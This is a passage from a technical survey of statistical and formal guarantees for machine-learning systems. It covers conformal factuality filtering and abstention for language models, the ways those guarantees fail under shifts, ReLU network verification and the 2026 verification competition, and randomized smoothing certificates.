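*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer, made less specific until it is likely enough to be true. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct because it follows from the fact that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The method treats each answer as representing the set of all statements that imply it, so a vaguer answer represents a larger set. The members of the set don't need to be listed. If the set contains the full truth, the answer is correct, so a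 coverage guarantee for the set is also a correctness guarantee for the answer.

The method splits a response into claims, gives each claim a confidence score, and deletes those that score too low. Calibration requires responses in which someone has labelled every claim true or false.

Suppose a system writes short biographies, and the developer has 99 labelled ones and a 90% target. One of them makes four claims:

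| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds | 0.95 | True |
| She trained as a chemist | 0.88 | True |
| She won a national prize | 0.71 | False |
| She had two children | 0.52 | True |

The system keeps only claims that score above a threshold. For this biography, 0.71 is the lowest threshold that removes the false claim, though it also removes the true claim about her children. The developer records 0.71, then records the lowest such threshold for each of the other 98 biographies, using 0 for any without a false claim. The developer sets the system's threshold to the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers. Suppose it is 0.85. By the rank argument, the highest-scoring false claim in a new biography has at least a 90% chance of scoring 0.85 or less, in which case the system deletes every false claim.

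If a new biography has claims scoring 0.93, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.60, the system keeps only the first two, even if all four are true. For an obscure person, the highest-scoring claim might reach only 0.80, so the system returns an empty answer. Under the theorem, this is a success because an empty answer contains no false claims. The proof depends on allowing empty answers, since in some responses even the highest-scoring claim is false.

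The 90% is therefore an average that includes the empty answers. If 40 of 100 biographies are empty, all ten permitted failures could fall among the other 60, so one in six of the biographies that contain text could include a false claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to answers from GPT-4. Filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on questions people had typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. Most of the claims remained in each case.

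Filtering removed much more text in other tests. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole response, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The losses are large mainly because confidence scores are only weakly related to whether a claim is true, so a threshold high enough to remove the false claims also removes many true ones.

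Cherian and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is a better score, which combines four existing scores using weights tuned to preserve more claims. In tests on medical questions with a 90% target, it raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The second is to set the guaranteed probability separately for each question, low enough to keep about 70% of the claims, and report it with the answer. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%.

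The theorem for the second remedy ensures that these probabilities are calibrated within groups of questions that the developer names in advance. For example, of the answers in a group that are given a probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claim. The groups matter because Cherian and colleagues found that answers filtered the ordinary way were correct much less often when their subjects were likely to be rare in the model's training data. Readers get more text under this scheme but also take more risk. An answer with a 63% guarantee has up to a 37% chance of containing a false claim, which may be too high for medical advice.

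### Answering only when the error rate is low enough

A system can also withhold doubtful answers and leave the rest intact. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among the answers their system gives. It samples ten answers to each question, measures how much their meanings vary, and declines to answer if they vary too much.

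The developer sets the cut-off using labelled calibration questions. For each candidate cut-off, the method counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then picks the most permissive cut-off whose bound is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, the confidence level is 95%, and one cut-off accepts 300 answers, of which 8 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2.7% and the upper bound is about 4.8%, so the cut-off passes. With nine errors, the bound would be about 5.2% and the cut-off would fail. When there are no errors, the bound is roughly the rule of three from the first section, so even an error-free cut-off needs about 60 accepted answers to pass.

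If every cut-off fails, the method reports that the limit is unattainable. The table gives some results for a 5% limit, from 100 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test halves. TriviaQA asks for free-form answers to trivia questions, and CommonsenseQA is multiple choice.

| Dataset and model | Error rate when answering everything | Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers given | Splits with no usable cut-off |
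|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 |
| TriviaQA, Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66% | 4.4% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4% | 5.5% | 86 |

Whether a limit is attainable depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B and Vicuna-7B had nearly the same error rate, but Vicuna-7B almost never had a usable cut-off.

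In the two rows where most splits produced no cut-off, the error rate among the answers given was above 5%. This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits how often calibration produces a bad cut-off. If most calibration sets produce no cut-off, the few that do may mostly be sets on which the model happened to make unusually few errors. A developer who kept collecting new calibration sets until one gave a cut-off would be selecting for such sets.

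The experiments also depart from the theorem, which requires the developer to fix the candidate cut-offs in advance and divide the permitted chance of failure among them. Dong and Shinnou took the cut-offs from the calibration scores and did not divide the chance of failure. The measured error rates are encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to limit a different quantity, the expected harm from bad answers averaged over all questions. The method decides whether a system should send an answer, withhold it or refer the question elsewhere. If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and gets five wrong, its error rate is 5% by this measure but 25% among the answers it gave. A person reading an answer needs the second figure. Both methods need known correct answers only for calibration. In use, they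 can rely on how well several responses agree, so they also work with commercial models that provide only text.

### Filtering answers based on reference texts

Many systems give the model relevant documents to work from, which reduces the number of false claims but guarantees nothing. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether claim filtering could add a guarantee. The datasets were biographies of 601 people, competition mathematics problems and search-engine questions. Each question came with suitable reference material, such as the person's Wikipedia page, so a failed document search could not affect the results.

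Even with good references, high factuality targets produced many empty answers. The usual measure of factuality counts an empty answer as correct, so a filter can score well by deleting everything. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, how often those answers were fully factual, and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question.

Larger models did not reliably give better confidence scores. Within the Qwen3 family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. A small model trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim matched or beat the language models while using a fraction of the computation.

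They then broke the exchangeability assumption in two ways. In the first test, they filtered small open models' output using a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims. Factuality sometimes fell below the target, especially on mathematics and at high targets. The scores of GPT-4's false claims did not predict how high the small models' false claims would score. Some scoring methods kept factuality on target for one model, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they did not consistently meet the target for other models.

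In the second test, they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones that another model had written to resemble errors a model might make. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of planted claims grew. Exchangeability failed because the calibration answers contained no planted claims. The scoring methods also scored many of the planted claims as high as true ones, so no threshold could remove the false claims without also removing much of the true text.

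### Changing the settings after calibration

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied two settings that operators often change. Quantization stores a model's internal numbers with less precision to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs.

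Lowering the temperature can push a correct answer out of a prediction set. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, and calibration has set the threshold at 15%, so all three are in the set. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 81%, 14% and 5%. Only the first option now meets the threshold. If the second was correct, the set no longer contains it, even though the model ranks the options in the same order.

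The audit covered eight small models, four multiple-choice or classification datasets, and 12 combinations of three precision levels and four temperatures. In the main test, the models ran at four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and the target coverage was 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used one of the other 11 combinations, and 50.8% for the worst of them. On CommonsenseQA, the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%.

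The theorem requires exchangeable scores, and scores produced under different settings are not exchangeable. The size of the effect on coverage was hard to predict. On a dataset of short encyclopedia entries, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Low temperatures caused the worst failures. The effect of quantization alone is less clear because the reported averages combine results from different calibration temperatures.

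All eight models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. A more accurate model should lose less coverage when the temperature falls, because sharpening can remove a correct answer only if the model did not rank it first. The model would still need to be recalibrated for the guarantee to apply.

The text a model sees alongside a question can also change its scores. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw peers unanimously give a wrong answer. Coverage fell because the scores were no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, even though the questions were the same.

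### Repairs and the data they need

If the operator knows the new settings, the simplest fix is to recalibrate with them. For multiple-choice questions, this requires only computing time, because the correct options have not changed. Recalibrating claim filtering takes more work, because the model writes different claims under the new settings and someone has to label them.

If the settings may vary without the operator's knowledge, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for every possible combination and using the most cautious resulting threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly all their tests, but it made the prediction sets larger. The method also requires labelled cases run under every combination, and it guarantees nothing for a combination the developer left out. They also tried pooling the calibration cases from all 12 combinations, but this gave only 68.6%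 coverage on MMLU-Pro in the main test, because a pooled threshold suits a random mixture of combinations and the test used only one.

Another of their methods uses the model's output to identify plausible settings, then applies the most cautious threshold among them. It can produce even larger sets because it splits the permitted 10% error between misjudging the settings and missing the answer.

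Chen and colleagues tried a similar repair for planted claims by planting some in the calibration answers too. This restored factuality when the share of planted claims was at least as large in the calibration answers as in the test answers, and failed when it was much smaller. Developers rarely know the share in the test answers in advance. Matching it also left many more answers empty, because the threshold had to rise.

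A change of subject between calibration and testing requires a different correction. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated conformal prediction on one subject of a multiple-choice test and tested it on another, for 16 models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had pairs where ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 90% coverage target, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs.

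Lin and colleagues extend the weighting from the previous section to text. A separate model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier then learns to tell the old subject's questions from the new subject's, and calibration questions that look more like the new subject's get more weight. With text, the usual allowance for the new question can grow so large that the set includes every option. The method replaces this allowance with the largest weight of any calibration question.

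The method raised median coverage for all 16 models and made severe shortfalls less common, though it produced modestly larger sets. It helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst. But the theorem guarantees only 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects. Calculating that gap requires labelled answers from the new subject.

The method needs labelled questions from the old subject and enough unlabelled questions from the new one to show how the two differ. Many operators could collect the unlabelled questions from their own users. The method cannot correct for a change in sampling temperature, because it bases its weights on the questions, which stay the same.

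### Who decides what is factual

In all these experiments, "correct" means that a labeller accepted the answer, and the labeller is often another model. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds for any labeller, whether an expert, a paid crowd worker or an automated fact-checker, so the guarantee is about that labeller's labels. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to label claims, and compared its labels with human ones.

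Li and colleagues counted a free-form answer as correct if a model scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or higher, and Dong and Shinnou used a threshold of 0.6. Similarity is a rough substitute for truth, since a sentence with one wrong date can closely resemble the correct sentence. The threshold also affects which guarantees are possible. When Li and colleagues raised it, the minimum achievable error rate went up.

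Labelling errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose that filtered answers satisfy the labeller 90% of the time, but in 5% of all cases the labeller approves an answer that still contains a false claim. The guarantee that an answer contains no false claims is then only 85%. These errors can be hard to notice. If the labeller and the model that scores the claims share a misconception, false claims based on it get both a high score and the label "true", and the threshold ends up too low to remove them. To find out how often the labeller approves false claims, a developer needs people to check a random sample of labels from the kinds of questions that users will ask.

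## Computer proofs about a trained network

The prediction sets of the last two sections may miss the true answer at a stated rate. A verifier is instead meant to rule out every failure in a region of inputs, however rarely those inputs occur. The user specifies the region, such as every image within a small distance of one photograph, and a set of forbidden outputs, such as those that rank a different label first. The verification problem is to decide whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. If one does, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. If none does, the verifier has to prove that every input in the region is safe, and there may be infinitely many.

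Much of the research concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU calculates a weighted sum, z, of numbers from the previous layer. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A small network can show how the main methods work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). At most one of the ReLUs is above zero for any input, so the output is the absolute difference between x1 and x2. Its largest value is 1, when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. This follows from the maximum of 1, but a verifier has to prove it with a method that also works for networks with thousands of ReLUs.

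### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and so does x2 − x1. Each ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1, so their sum, the output, lies between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the specification. To reach 2, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 1, which is impossible. The interval calculation cannot rule this out because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, as in the x − x example in the first section.

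Linear relaxation keeps track of the relationship. It bounds each ReLU by straight lines that depend on the ReLU's input, instead of by fixed numbers. If a ReLU's input z stays on one side of zero throughout the region, the ReLU is stable, and a single line describes it exactly. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph has a bend at zero. The line that joins the two ends of the graph then lies on or above it:

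ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU is therefore at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and the second is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x1 and x2 cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1. This bound equals the true maximum and proves the specification.

Any line through the bend with a slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others. With a slope of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the output is at least x1 − x2, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the inputs cancel again and the bound is 0, which is exact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, that automatically adjusts these slopes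 in small steps to tighten the final bound.

Only unstable ReLUs make the result less precise. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that adds one variable for each unstable ReLU to represent the possible error, and none for stable ReLUs. A larger input region usually makes more ReLUs unstable, so a verifier may easily prove a property for tiny changes to an image and fail for slightly larger ones.

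### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Splitting the example on the sign of x1 − x2 proves the bound of 1 even with plain intervals. If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 1. The same argument covers the other case, with the two ReLUs swapped.

Relaxation proved this bound without splitting, but its bound is too loose when the network has a third input. Suppose x3 also lies between 0 and 1, and each pair of inputs has its own pair of ReLUs, so the output is the sum of the three gaps between inputs. The largest gap equals the other two combined, so the output is twice the largest gap and never exceeds 2. Intervals give a bound of 6, because each of the six ReLUs can reach 1. Relaxation limits each gap to 1, which gives a bound of 3.

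To prove the bound of 2, the verifier first takes the case where x1 is at least x2. Relaxation still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x2 − x3. If x2 is at least x3, then x1 is also at least x3. Every ReLU is then stable, and the output simplifies to 2(x1 − x3), which is at most 2. If x3 is at least x2, the order of x1 and x3 is still undetermined, so the verifier splits once more. The case where x2 is at least x1 works the same way. The proof has six branches, one for each order of the three inputs, with a bound of 2 in each.

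This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound for each branch, discards the branch if the bound proves the specification, and otherwise splits it further. If the specification had been that the output never exceeds 3, relaxation would have proved it without splitting. Once every ReLU in a branch is stable, the network is a linear function there. Finding its exact maximum is then a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is therefore complete. Verifiers can split the range of an input instead of the sign at a ReLU. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

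### Why exact verification is hard

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, so the number of branches can be enormous. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems include many scheduling and routing puzzles, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every large case. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as these problems.

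Katz and colleagues encoded logical formulas as networks. The example above leads to another proof, outlined in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026). Suppose a host is seating guests at two tables and wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. This is the MaxCut problem, which is NP-hard. A network can represent each guest by an input that is 0 for one table and 1 for the other, with two ReLUs for each quarrelling pair, as in the example. Its output is then the number of separated pairs.

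The network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which match no seating, but these never raise its maximum output. If all the other inputs stay fixed, the output is a sum of V-shaped functions of the remaining input, so it is highest when that input is 0 or 1. The maximum is therefore the largest number of quarrelling pairs that the host can separate. With three guests who all quarrel with one another, it is 2, as in the three-input example. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output ever exceeds a given number would also solve the seating problem quickly.

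The difficulty comes from the bends in the ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that if a network has no ReLUs or other activation functions, verifying it means solving a linear program, which is easy. But if the user knows the network's weights only to within some tolerance, verification is hard even without ReLUs.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in an earlier argument by limiting how many digits a counterexample might need. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so accepting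 an approximate answer does not help in the worst case.

Having few inputs helps when the network is shallow. Soltanalian found the exact maximum of networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs by checking 8,436 combinations of boundaries, far fewer than the ReLUs' 4.3 billion or so on/off combinations. The number of combinations to check is roughly a power of the number of ReLUs, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. This growth is a serious obstacle for images with thousands of pixels, and Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no method can avoid it.

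A counterexample is usually easier to check than a proof, because it is a single input, while a proof may have to cover a huge number of branches. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) lists results showing that proving properties of ReLU networks is coNP-hard. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, some true properties have no short proof.

### Worst cases and particular networks

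NP-hardness means that every verifier will probably be slow on some networks. A particular network may still be easy to verify, since networks are not usually trained to solve hard problems such as seating problems. Even networks built from hard problems can be easy to verify when they are small. One benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, which allow up to 2^100 combinations of true and false. Four verifiers settled all 100 of its cases.

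Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced along with their hardness proof, shows why verification can be easier in practice than in the worst case. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It starts from values that may violate some of the ReLU rules and corrects the violations one by one, splitting a ReLU into active and inactive cases only when the corrections are not enough. Reluplex proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, which have up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations of active and inactive cases, and it could ignore many of the ReLUs in doing so.

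Soltanalian proves that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not always make exact verification easy. The proof adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight of some deliberately hard networks. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average for all the noisy versions. The simplex method is different, because its very slow worst cases depend on delicate coincidences that a little noise destroys, which explains why it is fast in practice. Soltanalian's theorem starts from networks that an adversary chooses, so it does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

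The difficulty of a proof can also depend on how a network represents its function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a tool called Relusplitter that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. This doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder for verifiers to prove.

### Aircraft advisories

The best-known test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues used 45 networks from an early prototype. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs, which describe the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft. It scores five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

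The benchmark has ten properties. One is the specification from the first section, about a distant, slow aircraft. Others require that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course, or always advises it when the intruder is far enough away. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 cases.

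Early verifiers took from seconds to days per case and never finished some cases. In the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. This is progress, but the networks have only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, so the results are weak evidence of how verifiers would perform on larger networks.

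The 47 failures are also useful, because each counterexample is a specific encounter between two aircraft that engineers can examine to decide whether the network is behaving dangerously or the specification is too strict.

### What a timeout means

A timeout means the verifier stopped before reaching an answer. The property may be true or false, and a different verifier or a longer time limit might settle it. If the verifier also searched for counterexamples and found none, that is weak evidence that the property holds, like a test without failures.

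Timeouts can make it impossible to compare networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used alpha-beta-CROWN to check six image classifiers for local robustness on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The classifiers had been trained with methods meant to make such proofs easier, but 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (5%) still timed out.

Two of these classifiers label small photographs and differ mainly in width. The specification allowed each colour value of each pixel to change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves it locally robust at the stated distance.

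| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The last column assumes that the property holds in every case that timed out. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could be more robust. A developer who chose between them by certified accuracy might partly be choosing the network that is easier to analyse. Certified accuracy is still a safe figure to report, because it counts every timeout as a failure.

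### The 2026 competition

The annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems. In 2026 its main ("regular") track had 13 verifiers and 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven and 16 for the year before, when alpha-beta-CROWN also won. The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The average time limit per benchmark ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. The organisers ran every verifier on rented computers of equal cost.

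A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore lost points overall unless at least 15 in 16 guesses were right. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100, for a maximum of 2,400 across all 24. The table gives the top four verifiers and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one that Kaulen entered as a baseline.

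| Verifier | Score | Proved | Refuted | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The lack of splitting probably explains much of this difference, though SuperSimple also ran without the graphics processor that the leading verifiers used.

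Vibecheck came close to the winner even though it was new and written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the methods above, including tuned slopes and branch and bound, and it incurred no penalties for wrong answers. The competition checks every counterexample by running the network, but it does not yet require proofs that a separate program can check. Confidence in Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs, and in its rivals' proofs, therefore depends on each verifier's code being correct. Several verifiers gave wrong answers, which a later section covers.

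The winner's 94% is not the chance of success on a new network. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of them. Other benchmarks exclude many easy cases by design. The teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track and can tune their verifiers to them. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Several organisers also entered verifiers, although the organisers published the results and scoring programs for anyone to check.

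### From the tested properties to safe behaviour

The networks in the regular track ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows how alpha-beta-CROWN did on some of them.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a simulated drone | 275 | The controller brings the drone towards a stable state | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
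| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted plans do not break physical limits by too much | 68 of 69 |
| Photo labelling with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |
| Photo labelling, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Photo labelling, VGG-16 network | 138 million | Same label after changes to chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network, but some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. The transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, were about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify. They use nonlinear operations besides ReLUs, and their specifications allow every pixel to change.

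Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, which is much narrower than what people usually mean by safety. A driver wants a car to recognise a stop sign in rain, at an angle or behind a branch. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark only tests whether the label stays the same under small changes in pixel values. Even so, no verifier proved any of its 45 properties, and alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Another benchmark models a physical change, the movement of a robot's camera, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties.

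The sentence classifiers have a more obvious connection to safety. One detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly, and the other deals with medical questions. The verifier works only with lists of 30 numbers, which a separate language model produces from each sentence and its rewordings. The specification covers the smallest box that contains those lists. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box also contains points that may not match any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never occur in use.

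Global robustness would extend beyond the neighbourhood of a single input. Athavale and colleagues verify a version that applies only when the network is confident about both labels, because a stricter version that required confidence in only one could fail even for networks that seemed secure. Their method handled up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 for the best earlier method for this kind of global robustness. Local verifiers can handle thousands of neurons.

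The control benchmarks come closest to an everyday idea of safety. In one, the task is to check whether a system that starts in a safe state will stay safe, for every state within stated limits rather than only near a few examples. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and they include a model of how the controlled system moves. The drone benchmark uses a second neural network to approximate the drone's motion. If that approximation is inaccurate, the proof may not hold for a real drone.

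A claim about a whole system therefore needs more than a proof about its network. In slides from a talk, published by the Topos Institute (2025), Matthew Daggitt divides the work into three parts. For a collision-avoidance system, an environment proof would show that advisories with certain properties keep the aircraft apart, given how aircraft move. An embedding proof would connect those properties, which concern distances and speeds, to the scaled numbers the network receives and produces. The competition tests the third part, the network proof. In *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt (2025) reports impressive progress on that part for small and medium-sized networks, but says that combining it with the other kinds of reasoning has made practical use harder than researchers expected.

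## Certificates from random sampling: randomized smoothing

The verifiers in the last section calculate with a network's weights, which gets harder as the network or the input region grows. Randomized smoothing does not need access to the weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. This majority vote is called the smoothed classifier, and a theorem gives a distance within which its label cannot change. The theorem uses only the votes, so it holds for any network. The guarantee does not cover the original network's label for the input without noise.

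### The radius formula

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard version of the theorem. It uses Gaussian noise, which changes each number in the image by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives the label "dog" to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then returns "dog" for every image closer to the original than

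R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for a share of 50% and 2.33 for 99%. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A standard test photograph has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the distance is that amount multiplied by 388, the square root of 150,528. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists this conversion among the standard guarantees. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows a change of only about 0.003 to every value at once, which is less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

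An attacker who alters fewer values can change each of them more. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. The random noise moves the image much farther, typically a distance of about 194 at σ = 0.5, which is about 170 times the certified radius.

### Why the label cannot change

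The proof is based on the worst network that fits the votes. The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and the network labels 99% of the cloud "dog". If an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves by the same distance in the same direction. The attack succeeds if "dog" loses its majority in the new cloud. In the worst network, the 1% with other labels lies where the smallest move makes this happen.

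Points not labelled "dog" reduce the new cloud's share of "dog" labels most where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For Gaussian noise, this ratio of densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with "dog" on the near side and another label on the far side. If 99% of the original cloud is on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image.

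If the image moves one standard deviation (0.5) towards the boundary, it is still 1.33 standard deviations away, and "dog" gets at least 91% of the votes. After a move of 1.0, it gets at least 63%. The share falls to 50% only at the boundary, a distance of 1.16 from the original image. Other networks with the same initial share of votes do at least as well, so the radius holds for all of them. It is also the largest radius provable from the share alone, because a network with this flat boundary might exist.

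### Sampling error, abstention and cost

Nobody can calculate the exact share of votes for a large network, so developers estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to count its votes. From that count they compute a lower confidence bound on the true share, which they use in the formula. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label "dog", the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.990, which gives the radius of 1.16 above.

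The confidence level leaves up to a 0.1% chance that unlucky noise produces a false certificate. That chance applies to each certificate separately, so a service that issued a million of them could expect up to 1,000 to be false.

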